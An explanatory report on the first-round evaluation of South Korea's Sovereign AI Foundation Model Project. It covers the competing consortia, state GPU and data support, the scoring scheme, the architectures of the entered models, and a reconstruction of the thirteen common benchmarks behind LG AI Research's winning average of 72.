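# The First-Round Evaluation of South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, January 2026

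## The project and the rules of its first round

The Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project is a South Korean government competition to build general-purpose AI models inside the country. The Ministry of Science and ICT invited applications in June 2025, chose five consortia in August and announced the results of the first evaluation on 15 January 2026. LG AI Research won that round with 90.2 of 100 points. English-language reports also call the project the "independent" or "proprietary" AI foundation model project, and Koreans shorten its name to "Dokpamo". In early 2025, officials still called it the "World Best LLM" project. An LLM, or large language model, works mainly with text.

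### What the government wanted

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can serve as the base for many products, such as a chatbot or an assistant for hospital staff. According to the South Korean government's action plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026) (in English, the National AI Strategy Committee's Korea AI Action Plan), the risk to security, the economy and control over data grows as the country's public services and state AI programmes depend more on the models of one foreign country or company. The plan therefore treats a domestic model as national infrastructure for administration, schools, medicine and care. It gives the science ministry until the end of 2027 to secure such models and directs the health ministry to plan a medical model built on them.

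That plan appeared after the first round, but the ministry gave much the same reasons when it announced the results. It also cited cultural dependence, according to the summary of its statement in MLex's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage advance* (2026). The project also serves a broader ambition of President Lee Jae-myung's government, to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?* calls an independent Korean model the most critical challenge within that goal.

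The ministry set the teams a target of at least 95% of the performance of global AI models released within the past six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*. This target is hard to keep meeting because foreign models keep improving, so a team that doesn't improve its own model falls below it. Edaily reports that officials speak of a "moving target" and revise the development goals every six months.

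*LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model* (Kim, 2026) interprets the 95% figure as 95% of the leading models' benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, marked in a set way so that different models' scores can be compared. The figure is imprecise because a model can reach 95% of a rival's score on one benchmark and 60% on another, and because the result also depends on the choice of rival. When the ministry chose its five teams in August 2025, it had not yet decided how to test them.

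### What counts as a domestic model

The ministry's definition of a domestic model depends on how developers build it. A model contains billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine its behaviour. It receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), combines them with its weights in a long chain of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Before training, the weights are random and the output is nonsense. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. This stage generally uses most of the computing power and data.

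In fine-tuning, a developer trains existing weights further on much less data, to make the model follow instructions or to teach it a specialized field. Those weights can come from another developer. Many laboratories publish open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, so a Korean company could fine-tune a foreign model on Korean text and have a respectable product at a fraction of the cost of training one from scratch.

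According to Digital Today, the ministry's project notice required a model that its Korean developer had taken through every stage from design to pre-training, and excluded derivatives made by fine-tuning a foreign one. This independence requirement was a separate condition that carried no points. Naver Cloud failed it and was eliminated, although its total score placed it among the top four.

A mixture-of-experts design affects what a model costs to run. The developer splits parts of the model into many parallel blocks, called experts, and adds a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. SK Telecom (2025) labels its entry, A.X K1, "519B-A33B" because it has 519 billion weights, of which 33 billion, or about 6%, are active for each token. The computation per token is closer to that of a 33-billion-weight model, but the operator still needs enough memory to hold all 519 billion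 weights.

### From fifteen applicants to five elite teams

The call opened on 20 June 2025 and closed on 21 July. Applicants could apply as consortia, and each had to include university or graduate students. Fifteen consortia applied. They included the internet companies Naver and Kakao, the telecom operators KT and SK Telecom, the university KAIST and a handful of start-ups, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development*. A review of the written applications cut the field to ten. After a second review, which included presentations, the ministry named five "elite teams" on 4 August. *Korea picks 5 top teams to lead national AI development* (Choi, 2025) lists the five eliminated in the second review as Kakao, KT, KAIST, Konan Technology and Motif Technologies.

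The reviewers looked at technical ability and experience, the quality of the goals, the development strategy, and the expected benefit to others. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reports that the ministry viewed favorably the teams' plans to let other companies use their models commercially. The call had also given applicants a financial reason to release more as open source, since the government's share of the costs depended on how much they released, as well as on the size of the company. Digital Today's *Govt launches repechage for sovereign AI foundation model project after first review* reports that some in the industry guessed Kakao was rejected because its partnership with OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, was a poor fit for a project about sovereignty. The ministry did not give that reason.

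The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) set out who was in each team and what each proposed:

| Elite team | Some of its partners | Proposal in August 2025 | State-funded GPUs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | Twelve Labs (a US start-up), universities | A single "omni" model for several kinds of data | No |
| Upstage | Nota, Lablup, Flitto | "Solar WBL", on a par with the global leaders | Yes |
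| SK Telecom | Krafton, 42dot, Rebellions | AI agents for the public and for industry | No |
| NC AI | Lotte Innovate, universities | A 200-billion-parameter language model package | Yes |
| LG AI Research | LG Uplus, LG CNS, FuriosaAI | A high-performance model, both general and specialised | Yes |

### Chips, data and money for staff

The combined support came to 200 billion won, roughly 140 million US dollars. Much of the cost was for GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips on which developers train models. The government had set aside 157.6 billion won to lease them from private owners until mid-2026, when it planned to switch to chips it was buying itself. For the second half of 2025, the ministry offered 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100s. Renting 1,000 GPUs for one team during that half-year cost the state 31 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's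 *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*.

Two of the five teams, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, received no state-funded GPUs in the first round because they had won a separate tender to supply the project's GPUs. They became eligible for state-funded ones only from the second half of 2026. This mattered little to SK Telecom, which planned to train on its own cluster of more than 1,000 B200s, about twice what the ministry was lending to other teams. Because the teams did not have equal computing power, the first-round scores don't show which team made the best use of a given number of chips.

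All five teams asked for data. The ministry set aside 10 billion won to buy datasets for them jointly, including material from the National Archives, the statistics office and the patent office, and another 20 billion for broadcast video. Each team also received 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets, slightly less than the 3 to 5 billion a year advertised in the call. The government also offered to match up to 2 billion won a year in pay and research costs for researchers a team recruited from abroad, but only Upstage applied.

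The ministry planned to evaluate the teams every six months and drop one each time, continuing support only for those that remained. This would leave four teams in the first half of 2026, three in the second half and two in 2027, but in January 2026 the ministry moved the choice of the final two up to the end of that year. All five teams received a "K-AI" emblem at a launch ceremony on 9 September 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Five National AI Teams Receive 'K-AI' Emblem at Project Launch Ceremony*. They then had less than four months to produce a model.

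### The agencies

The ministry owns the project and took the final decisions. Three public agencies carried out much of the work:

- The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) supplied the GPUs and negotiated the evaluation rules together with the ministry and the teams.
- The National Information Society Agency (NIA) supplied data and ran a benchmark of its own, worth 10 points.
- The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), Korea's standards and testing body for the industry, oversaw the project jointly with NIPA, according to Jie, and released the results with NIPA and the ministry.

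The Korean AI Safety Institute, a state body that studies the risks of AI systems, worked with NIA on the questions about reliability and safety. A fourth agency, the Institute for Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation, helped launch the call for applicants.

NIA was involved in both the training data and the test. ETRI, a government research institute in NC AI's consortium, confirms that NIA provided data and says that NIPA provided chips. NIA had to keep its test questions out of the data it provided. All five teams had access to the shared datasets, so any leak through them would have raised scores generally more than it would have favoured one team.

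### A hundred points

In the June call the ministry had sketched an evaluation with a contest before the public and experts, Korean and international benchmarks, checks of Korean-language ability and safety, and a count of how many other models developers had derived from each entry. The scheme it settled on looked different:

| Component | Points | What it consisted of |
|---|---|---|
| NIA benchmark | 10 | Mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability and safety |
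| Global common benchmarks | 20 | Thirteen international tests, the same for every team |
| Global individual benchmarks | 10 | Five tests against a leading foreign model that the team had named as its target |
| Expert assessment | 35 | Ten outside specialists reviewing technical reports, training logs and plans |
| User assessment | 25 | 49 professional AI users trying out websites built on the models |

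The rules no longer included a count of derived models, which was sensible because the models were only weeks old. The general public had no share of the points either. Professional AI users, including heads of AI start-ups, took the public's place and judged both usefulness and running costs.

Tests with fixed answers or scoring rules accounted for at most 40 of the 100 points, and people's judgement accounted for the rest. The expert assessment covered each team's further plans and expected contribution to the wider economy, as well as the model it had built. The 95% target, the project's most quoted figure, had only a small place in the scheme. The component that compared a Korean model directly with a named foreign one carried 10 points, and the team chose the foreign model. A high total therefore reflects how well a team did at the whole assignment, and a team could earn one without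 its model coming within 5% of the world's best.

The competitors also helped write the rules. The ministry had said in August that it would settle the method in consultation with the elite teams, and Digital Today reports that the ministry and NIPA held several in-depth discussions with all five before the criteria were final. Consulting them made sense because the teams were building different kinds of model, and a company that had agreed to the tests would have little reason to complain about them after losing. But teams that know what will be tested can prepare for it, and all five had an interest in tests that would make Korean models look good. Since all five took part in the discussions, the scores are better evidence of how the teams compare with each other than of how their models would handle tasks that nobody had agreed on beforehand.

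### The end of the first round

The teams presented their models to the public on 30 December 2025 at Coex, a convention centre in southern Seoul. Disputes began almost at once over whether some teams had borrowed too much from existing open-source models. On 11 January 2026, before the official results were out, LG AI Research announced that its model K-EXAONE had come first on ten of the thirteen common benchmarks, with an average score of 72.

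On 15 January, the ministry's Second Vice Minister, Ryu Je-myung, told reporters that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage would advance to the second round, and that NC AI and Naver Cloud were out. The plan had been to eliminate one team and continue with four. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the two eliminated teams had ten days to appeal, and that the ministry would seek a new fourth team through an open call, which was open to both of them. Naver said the same day that it would not reapply.

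## The five models that were entered

LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI each entered one text-only large language model. Naver Cloud presented two much smaller models that can also process images and sound. The largest entry, SK Telecom's A.X K1, has about 65 times as many weights as the smallest, Naver's 8B Omni. All date from the last days of 2025. By August 2026 the surviving teams had moved on to K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X K2 and Solar Open2, according to Lee's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026).

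The table uses B for billion, T for trillion and K for thousand. Context length is the number of tokens a model can process at once.

| Model and team | Weights: total / active | Training tokens | Training hardware | Context length | Input | Licence | Main partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE, LG AI Research | 236B / 23B | 11T | State-funded GPUs | 256K | Text | Open weights | LG Uplus, LG CNS, FuriosaAI, Eastsoft |
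| A.X K1, SK Telecom | 519B / 33B | About 10T | 1,024 H200s, later 1,536 GPUs | 128K | Text | Open weights | Krafton, 42dot, Rebellions, Liner, SelectStar, Seoul National University, KAIST |
| Solar Open, Upstage | 102.6B / 12B | 19.7T | 480 B200s | 128K | Text | Open weights | Nota, Lablup, Flitto |
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think, Naver Cloud | 32B / 32B | 6T in the first of four stages | No state-funded GPUs | 32K by the third stage | Text, images, video; speech through added modules | Open weights; conditions on commercial use | Twelve Labs, universities |
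| HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni, Naver Cloud | 8B / 8B | 2.6T of mixed text, images and sound, after text-only training | No state-funded GPUs | 32K | Text, images, sound | Open weights; conditions on commercial use | Twelve Labs, universities |
| VAETKI, NC AI | 112.2B / 10.1B | 9.8T | 1,016 H100s | 32K | Text | MIT (allows almost any use) | Lotte Innovate, POSCO DX, NHN, MBC, ETRI, Korea University, Seoul National University, KAIST |

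The consortia overlapped. SK Telecom lists Seoul National University and KAIST among its members, and Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research* also lists both in NC AI's team.

### How K-EXAONE processes a text

LG's previous main model, EXAONE 4.0, had 32 billion weights and used all of them for every token. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) explains that Korean developers had kept to models of about that size because they lacked enough AI chips and data centres. With the state's GPUs, LG built a model seven times as large and switched to a mixture-of-experts design to limit the computation needed.

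Processing starts with the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. LG enlarged the vocabulary from 100,000 to 150,000 entries and gave about a fifth of it to common sequences of words. LG AI Research's *Korea's Flagship AI, Completed with Proprietary Technology* gives the example of "New York", which used to take two tokens and now takes one. Each token now covers 29% more Korean text, so the model processes fewer tokens.

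The tokens then pass through 48 layers. Each layer begins with attention, the step that brings in information from earlier in the text. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and mixes those tokens' values, giving more weight to closer matches.

A global attention layer compares each token with every earlier one, so the ten-thousandth token of a document needs about ten thousand comparisons in that layer. A sliding-window layer compares each token with only the most recent 128, roughly a paragraph. K-EXAONE has 36 sliding-window layers and 12 global ones, arranged in a repeating pattern of three to one. The global layers let a clause on the first page of a contract affect an answer about page 50.

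In every layer except the first, attention is followed by 128 experts and one shared expert that processes every token. A router scores the 128 experts for each token and sends it to the eight with the highest scores. The model uses about 23 billion of its 236 billion weights for each token. Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others with little to learn from, so during training LG added a small penalty for uneven use.

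Finally, the model produces its probabilities for the next token. An extra block of about half a billion weights drafts the token after that, and the main model checks the draft. When the draft is right, the model produces an additional token with little extra computation. LG reports that the model generates text about 1.5 times as fast this way.

### The 70% saving

LG also says that its attention design uses 70% less memory and computation than EXAONE 4.0, according to The Korea Times' *LG's K-EXAONE delivers top benchmark results*. EXAONE 4.0 already mixed global and sliding-window layers, but LG has since cut the window from 4,096 tokens to 128. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. A global layer stores them for the whole text, but a sliding-window layer stores them only for its window,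 so a shorter window uses less memory.

By a rough calculation, the narrower window saves proportionally less as a text grows beyond 4,096 tokens. At that length, the old window makes each of K-EXAONE's 48 layers store the entire text, for a total of 48 × 4,096, or 196,608, stored tokens. With the new window, the 12 global layers store 49,152 and the 36 sliding-window layers store 4,608, for a total of 53,760. This saves 73%, close to LG's figure. The saving falls to 26% for a text of 32,768 tokens and to 4% at the full 256K, where the global layers hold nearly all the stored tokens. Compared with a model that has global attention in all 48 layers, K-EXAONE saves about 75% on any long text.

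The 70% reduction can't apply to the whole model. K-EXAONE's weights take up about seven times as much memory as EXAONE 4.0's at the same precision. It has 23 billion active weights compared with EXAONE 4.0's 32 billion, which reduces the computation outside attention by only about 28%. The figure is plausible for attention alone at short to medium context lengths.

An LG official told The Korea Times that K-EXAONE runs well even on A100-class GPUs, an older generation of Nvidia chips. This is useful to Korean companies and agencies that can't get newer chips, though they would need several A100s, because the model takes 472 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and the larger version of the A100 holds 80.

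### What the chips allowed

Lee Jin-sik, who leads LG's EXAONE Lab, said that LG had used only about half of its available training data because of the deadline and limited infrastructure. If he meant half of the tokens, LG had about 22 trillion available and trained on 11 trillion. Lee made the claim while promising better models, and outsiders can't check it, but the compute figures make it plausible that LG was limited by chips and time rather than by data.

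SK Telecom published the fullest account of these limits. It had about four months for the whole project and could give pre-training some 75 days. In 2025 the company had planned to use its new cluster of B200s, but SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) bases the budget on 1,024 H200s, an older chip. For the speed of each chip, SK Telecom assumed 3.84 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, an estimate based on the efficiency that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published for its own training. An operation here is one addition or multiplication. The budget follows:

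1,024 GPUs × 75 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 3.84 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 2.55 × 10²⁴ operations

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The rule reproduces LG's published total almost exactly, since 6 × 23 billion × 11 trillion gives 1.52 × 10²⁴. With 33 billion active weights, SK Telecom's computing budget would be enough for at most 12.9 trillion tokens. The company trained its model on about 10 trillion, which takes 1.98 × 10²⁴ operations by the same rule. The rest of the budget could go to attention, which the rule ignores, and to lost time.

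SK Telecom therefore had to choose between a larger model and more training. The same budget could have trained a model with only 12 billion active weights, like Upstage's Solar Open, on about 35 trillion tokens. The company chose the larger model, and acknowledges in the *A.X K1 Technical Report* that it put knowledge and speed in use ahead of the most efficient training. It also intended A.X K1 as a "teacher model" whose output can help train models of under 70 billion weights.

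SK Telecom had planned this budget in advance, and it later raised the number of GPUs to 1,536. It trained the model on about 7 trillion tokens of general knowledge, 1.66 trillion of harder material such as science and reasoning, and 0.6 trillion of long texts. With a tight schedule, it left out sliding-window attention, which had done well in small experiments but was unreliable in trial runs at scale. To save memory, it instead used multi-head latent attention, a method DeepSeek had introduced that stores the keys and values in compressed form.

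LG's pre-training needed about three-quarters as many operations as SK Telecom's. At the speed SK Telecom assumed, its 1,024 H200s would have finished K-EXAONE's pre-training in about 45 days. LG still won the round, so computing power alone did not decide the ranking.

### Solar Open and VAETKI

Upstage and NC AI built models of nearly the same size, with about 100 billion weights, but trained them quite differently.

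Upstage had 480 B200s, close to the 512 the ministry offered, and three months for pre-training. The Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) explains that the team chose a model size to fit these limits, about 100 billion weights with about 10 billion active. The team tested design choices on a prototype a tenth of that size. It kept the routing close to that of two open-weight models known to work, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese GLM-4.5, with each token sent to eight of 128 experts plus a shared one. A developer can copy a published design and still train its own weights from random values, a distinction that became important in the disputes over independence.

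Upstage's main problem was a shortage of Korean text, which makes up only 0.8% of the indexed web. The team used other open models to generate 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data, almost a quarter of its training data, and the synthetic share reached 64% in the later phases of training. It also built a tokenizer with an unusually large vocabulary and oversampled Korean text to train it. On Korean answers without written-out reasoning, each Solar Open token covers 36% more text than a gpt-oss token, so Korean takes less compute to process.

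NC AI proposed a model with 200 billion weights in August but delivered VAETKI, which has 112 billion. *VAETKI 모델 소개* ("Introduction to the VAETKI model") lists the data sets used in training, and nearly all of the data is public. Three English-language or programming collections, Nemotron-CC-v2, DCLM-baseline and The Stack v2, supply more than four-fifths of the 9.8 trillion tokens. The two collections labelled as Korean contain 123 billion tokens, or 1.3%. With support from the National Information Society Agency, NC AI also prepared 7.6 billion tokens for pre-training, less than a thousandth of the total.

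VAETKI received the least training of the four large text models. By the rule of six operations, its pre-training took about 0.6 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with 1.4 × 10²⁴ for Solar Open. NC AI trained it on 1,016 H100s, which calculate about as fast as H200s. At the speed SK Telecom assumed, this would have taken less than three weeks. NC AI may have run the chips less efficiently or started late. ETRI's project manager mentions early difficulties in obtaining resources, without giving details. The chips were on the platform of Naver Cloud, a direct competitor.

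Reports differ on two points about VAETKI. Digital Today counts 14 institutions in the consortium, while the model card lists 13. The Korea Times' report on the December presentation, *Consortia unveil models for national AI project* (2025), called VAETKI multimodal (able to handle several kinds of data), but the card for the 112-billion-weight version describes a language model. The second difference probably arose because NC AI originally planned to build a large language model and then derive a multimodal one from it.

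### Which Naver model the evaluators scored

Naver Cloud's announcement, NAVER (2025), names two models, 8B Omni and 32B Think, and presents both as the first outcome of the company's work for the project. The Korea Times mentioned only "HyperCLOVA X OMNI" in its report on the presentation. The Asia Business Daily's *Beyond "Book-Smart LLMs"... Naver Cloud Targets On-Site AX with "Omnimodal"* listed both but called 32B Think "32B Sync".

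The NAVER Cloud HyperCLOVA X Team's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a language model with an image encoder attached. The encoder turns pictures and video into lists of numbers, which the model processes alongside text tokens before answering in text. For speech, NAVER added one module that transcribes the user's words and another that reads the answer aloud. According to NAVER's *HyperCLOVA X OMNI* (2026), this arrangement adds delay and limits the kinds of output.

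8B Omni can produce pictures and sound itself. According to the same team's *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), Naver added tokens for pieces of images and sound to the model's vocabulary, so the model predicts the next piece of a picture the same way it predicts the next piece of a word. Separate decoders then turn these tokens into pixels or sound waves. Naver described the model as a starting point. The company wanted to test the method cheaply at a small size and compare the result with similar models before scaling up.

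Naver Cloud's benchmark scores most likely came from 32B Think. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* links the dispute over Naver's independence to the borrowed image encoder in 32B Think, and reports that Naver Cloud passed the benchmark evaluation. 32B Think was also the model Naver had built for reasoning and using software tools. But Digital Today doesn't specify which model was tested, and the expert reviewers could have considered both of Naver's models, since they were assessing the team's whole plan.

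### One scale for unlike models

Total size is a poor guide to how unequal the contest was. 32B Think uses all its weights for every token, so it needs about as much computation per token as A.X K1, which uses 33 billion of its weights. The extra weights give A.X K1 more room to store knowledge, but at two bytes per weight, its weights alone take up more than 1,000 gigabytes, enough to fill thirteen 80-gigabyte chips. NAVER's *HyperCLOVAX SEED Think 32B* specifies four such chips for 32B Think.

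Benchmark scores don't account for any of this. That suits the ministry's goal of approaching the world's best models, since a hospital or a school wants correct answers whatever the model's size. The scores are less suited to judging which team has the best methods, because a team whose small model comes close to a large one may be more skilled than its score suggests. In the first round, only the expert and user panels could allow for size.

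All five teams had goals beyond text when the ministry chose them, The Korea Times reported at the time, but only Naver made images and sound the centre of its first entry. Written questions don't test these abilities, and training for them can even lower a model's score, because learning from pictures and sound tends to erase some of what the model has learned from text. The Naver team discusses this problem in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni*. Text made up only a fifth of the mixture in the main multimodal stage of that model's training, and the team had to adjust the training to protect its language ability. The risk was lower for 32B Think, because Naver added images only after pre-training it on text.

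Context length matters for the tests on long texts. K-EXAONE can take in 256K tokens. VAETKI's limit is 32K, so it could only have handled longer documents in pieces or with parts cut out. A.X K1's nominal limit is 128K, but SK Telecom stopped its long-text pre-training at 32K. LG trained K-EXAONE up to the full 256K and repeated each stage until the model could reliably find a single fact hidden in a text of the target length.

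## The thirteen common benchmarks and LG's average of 72

LG AI Research earned 14.4 of the 20 points for the 13 global common benchmarks, more than any other team. That is 72% of the points, which matches the average of 72 that LG had announced four days before the ministry published its results. The score doesn't show whether LG took ten first places, as the company claimed.

### LG's announcement of 11 January

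LG AI Research's press release *LG Rolls outs 'K-EXAONE'* (2026) presents the 13 tests as part of the official criteria and K-EXAONE's average as the highest of the five. The Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally* calls the tests the project's primary criteria, although they made up only a fifth of the total score.

The ministry described the tests by area, which according to Digital Today included agents, mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, and instruction following. LG gave the press a chart comparing the five models on the 13 tests, and Digital Today printed it with its report. But the text of LG's press release and of the articles that carried the chart does not name the tests, identify the three that K-EXAONE failed to win, or give the other four teams' averages.

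A reporter asked for the other companies' scores at the ministry's briefing on 15 January. The ministry had decided to withhold scores and rankings to avoid harming the companies, according to the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). The ministry published only the best score for this component, so the other four averages are unknown, except that none was higher than LG's.

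It is also unclear who ran the tests. When LG presented K-EXAONE on 30 December, it gave results from its own assessment on "13 key benchmark items", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Reduced Computation, Outperforming ChatGPT... LG AI Research Unveils 'K-Exaone'*. These were probably the same 13 tests, since the teams had helped settle the criteria. To claim first place in January, LG also needed results for its four rivals. It could have got them from the evaluators, taken them from the rivals' technical reports, or tested the rivals' open-weight models itself. The Korea Times reported the claim while the evaluation was still under way, and credited its graph of the five models to LG.

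### From 72 to 14.4

The conversion takes one line:

72 ÷ 100 × 20 = 14.4

LG published its average before the ministry published its score, so LG can't have calculated the average from that score. A match to the decimal place is unlikely to be a coincidence. Allowing for rounding, a score of 14.4 corresponds to an average between 71.75 and 72.25.

The ministry almost certainly awarded points in proportion to each team's plain average. LG received 14.4 points out of 20, but would have received all 20 if the ministry had given full marks to the best team or awarded points by rank.

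The ministry's score matches LG's average, but published accounts of the results don't name anyone who ran the 13 common tests. The match independently confirms LG's average only if the evaluators ran the tests themselves. If they used results that the teams submitted, it shows only that they accepted LG's results.

Only LG claims that it took ten first places. The average can't confirm this, because a team can have the highest average after winning ten tests narrowly or four by a wide margin. First places earned no points, so the ministry had no reason to count them.

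Under this rule, each point in a team's average added a fifth of a point to its evaluation score. To gain one point on a rival, a team had to average five points higher, a combined 65 points across the 13 tests.

### A probable list

The technical reports of LG and SK Telecom contain a strong clue to the 13 tests. The two companies tested their models on many different things, but exactly 13 tests appear in both reports:

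- knowledge and reasoning: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam
- mathematics: AIME 2025 and HRM8K
- programming: LiveCodeBench v6
- agents: τ²-Bench
- instruction following: IFBench and IFEval
- long texts: AA-LCR
- Korean knowledge and language: KMMLU-Pro, CLIcK and KoBALT

This list is a reconstruction, not the ministry's own, but it reproduces several published figures. K-EXAONE's scores in the *K-EXAONE Technical Report* average 72.1 on these tests. That alone would be weak evidence for the list, because the 25 tests in LG's main table average 69.5 and many other selections of 13 would also average about 72.

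The December figures are harder to explain as coincidence. LG had said its average on the 13 tests was 104% of its target. The Korea Times reported the same percentage as a comparison with two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B from the Chinese company Alibaba. On the 13 shared tests, K-EXAONE's average is 103.9% of gpt-oss-120b's and 103.7% of Qwen3-235B's, and both round to 104%. The match depends on using only the telecom part of τ²-Bench, as SK Telecom did in its report. With all three parts, the ratios fall to 103.4% and 102.2%.

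The list is also consistent with ten first places for K-EXAONE. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has a higher published score than K-EXAONE on two of the 13 tests, KMMLU-Pro and CLIcK, so K-EXAONE would have come first on ten if one of the other three teams beat it on one more. However, four of the tests, including HRM8K, are in Korean, which counts against the list because the ministry called this component global. The list is probably right or nearly right, but anything that depends on it is an estimate.

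### What the tests ask

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, most with ten possible answers, in subjects such as law, physics, history and economics. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by specialists to be hard for anyone outside the field, even with a search engine. For example, a model might have to identify which of four compounds a series of chemical reactions produces.

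On such tests, LG instructed the model to reason step by step and put the letter of its answer on the last line. A program then compared that letter with the correct one. The score is the percentage of correct answers. A model that guessed at random would get about 25 on GPQA-Diamond and a little over 10 on MMLU-Pro.

Humanity's Last Exam collects questions at the edge of expert knowledge, and its makers discarded those that the models of the time could answer. Many questions require a short written answer, which a program can't always grade by matching it word for word with the correct one, so LG used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. LG also left out the questions with pictures because K-EXAONE can't process images.

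AIME is an American competition for strong secondary-school students. The 2025 papers contain 30 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a guess is almost never right. The model puts its answer in a marked box, and a program extracts it. Testers usually repeat the test because 30 problems is a small number. *First-step Evaluation Report* describes one set-up in which the model attempts every problem ten times and its score is the share of its 300 answers that are correct. LG must also have averaged several attempts, since a single attempt at the 30 problems can score 90.0 or 93.3 but not the 92.8 it reported. HRM8K tests mathematics in Korean, using problems from Korean exams and competitions as well as translations of English ones.

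LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests. The model reads a description of the task, with limits on running time, and writes a program. The program counts as correct only if it passes every test, using inputs the model has not seen.

τ²-Bench tests a model as a customer-service agent. A second language model plays the customer, for example someone whose mobile data has stopped working. The agent has a written company policy and software tools for looking up and changing the customer's account. In the telecom part the customer has tools too, such as a switch for flight mode, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them. At the end a program checks whether the account and the phone are in the right state. A polite conversation that leaves the phone broken scores zero.

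IFEval and IFBench give a model a writing task with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a given word in a given sentence. Neither benchmark scores the quality of the writing. IFEval is older, and IFBench uses less familiar conditions.

For AA-LCR, the model reads a set of documents, typically totaling around 100,000 tokens, and answers questions that require combining facts from several places. A language model grades the answers.

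The three remaining tests are multiple-choice and concern Korea. KMMLU-Pro draws on licensing exams for professions such as law and medicine, CLIcK covers Korean language and culture, and KoBALT tests fine points of Korean grammar and meaning.

### What the teams reported themselves

The table gives the teams' own figures for the 13 tests, all with the models reasoning at length before answering. SK Telecom's figures come from the *A.X K1 Technical Report*. Those for Solar Open come from *Solar Open 2 250B*, Upstage's page for the model's successor, which includes fewer of the tests.

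| Test | K-EXAONE | A.X K1 | Solar Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.8 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 79.1 | 74.0 | 66.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.6 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 92.8 | 89.8 | – |
| HRM8K | 90.9 | 89.4 | – |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 56.5 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom part | 73.5 (all three parts: 73.2) | 58.1 | – |
| IFBench | 67.3 | 64.7 | 57.7 |
| IFEval | 89.7 | 80.4 | – |
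| AA-LCR | 53.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| KMMLU-Pro | 67.3 | 68.1 | – |
| CLIcK | 83.9 | 84.9 | – |
| KoBALT | 61.8 | 48.8 | – |
| **Average of the 13** | **72.1** | **66.2** | – |

K-EXAONE leads A.X K1 on 11 of the 13 tests and Solar Open on all six that have a Solar Open figure. These numbers make LG's claim to first place believable even without the official results. A.X K1's average of 66.2 converts to 13.2 points, which would have put SK Telecom about 1.2 points behind LG if the list is right and the evaluators' results resembled SK Telecom's own.

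The AA-LCR, τ²-Bench and KoBALT tests account for almost 60% of the gap between the two models. A.X K1 probably does poorly on AA-LCR because its long-text training stopped at about a third of the length that a typical AA-LCR question requires. The two models have similar scores on school mathematics and general knowledge, although A.X K1 has more than twice as many weights.

### Why small differences mean little

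Companies choose the settings when they test their own models, and some settings change the scores a lot. The largest effect in LG's report comes from reasoning. K-EXAONE can write out its reasoning before it answers or answer directly, which is faster and cheaper. Without reasoning, its AIME score falls from 92.8 to 44.6 and its average on the 13 tests falls from 72.1 to 56.5. An agency that runs the model in the cheaper mode would get much weaker performance than the 72 suggests.

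A test can also have several scores. LG's 73.2 on τ²-Bench combines 78.6 for the retail part, 60.4 for airline and 73.5 for telecom. LG weighted the parts by their number of tasks, which puts K-EXAONE slightly above the plain average of 70.8 because the airline part is the smallest. SK Telecom reported only telecom, so its 58.1 is comparable to LG's 73.5 rather than the overall 73.2. The difference is negligible here, but it would have mattered if SK Telecom had reported only the airline part.

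SK Telecom scored IFBench with a "loose" rule and IFEval with a "strict" one. Under the loose rule, an answer still passes if it meets the conditions after the program removes formatting or an opening line such as "Here is your text". LG's table gives one score for each of these tests without naming the rule. For LiveCodeBench, SK Telecom used problems from February to May 2025, and problems from a different period would be easier or harder.

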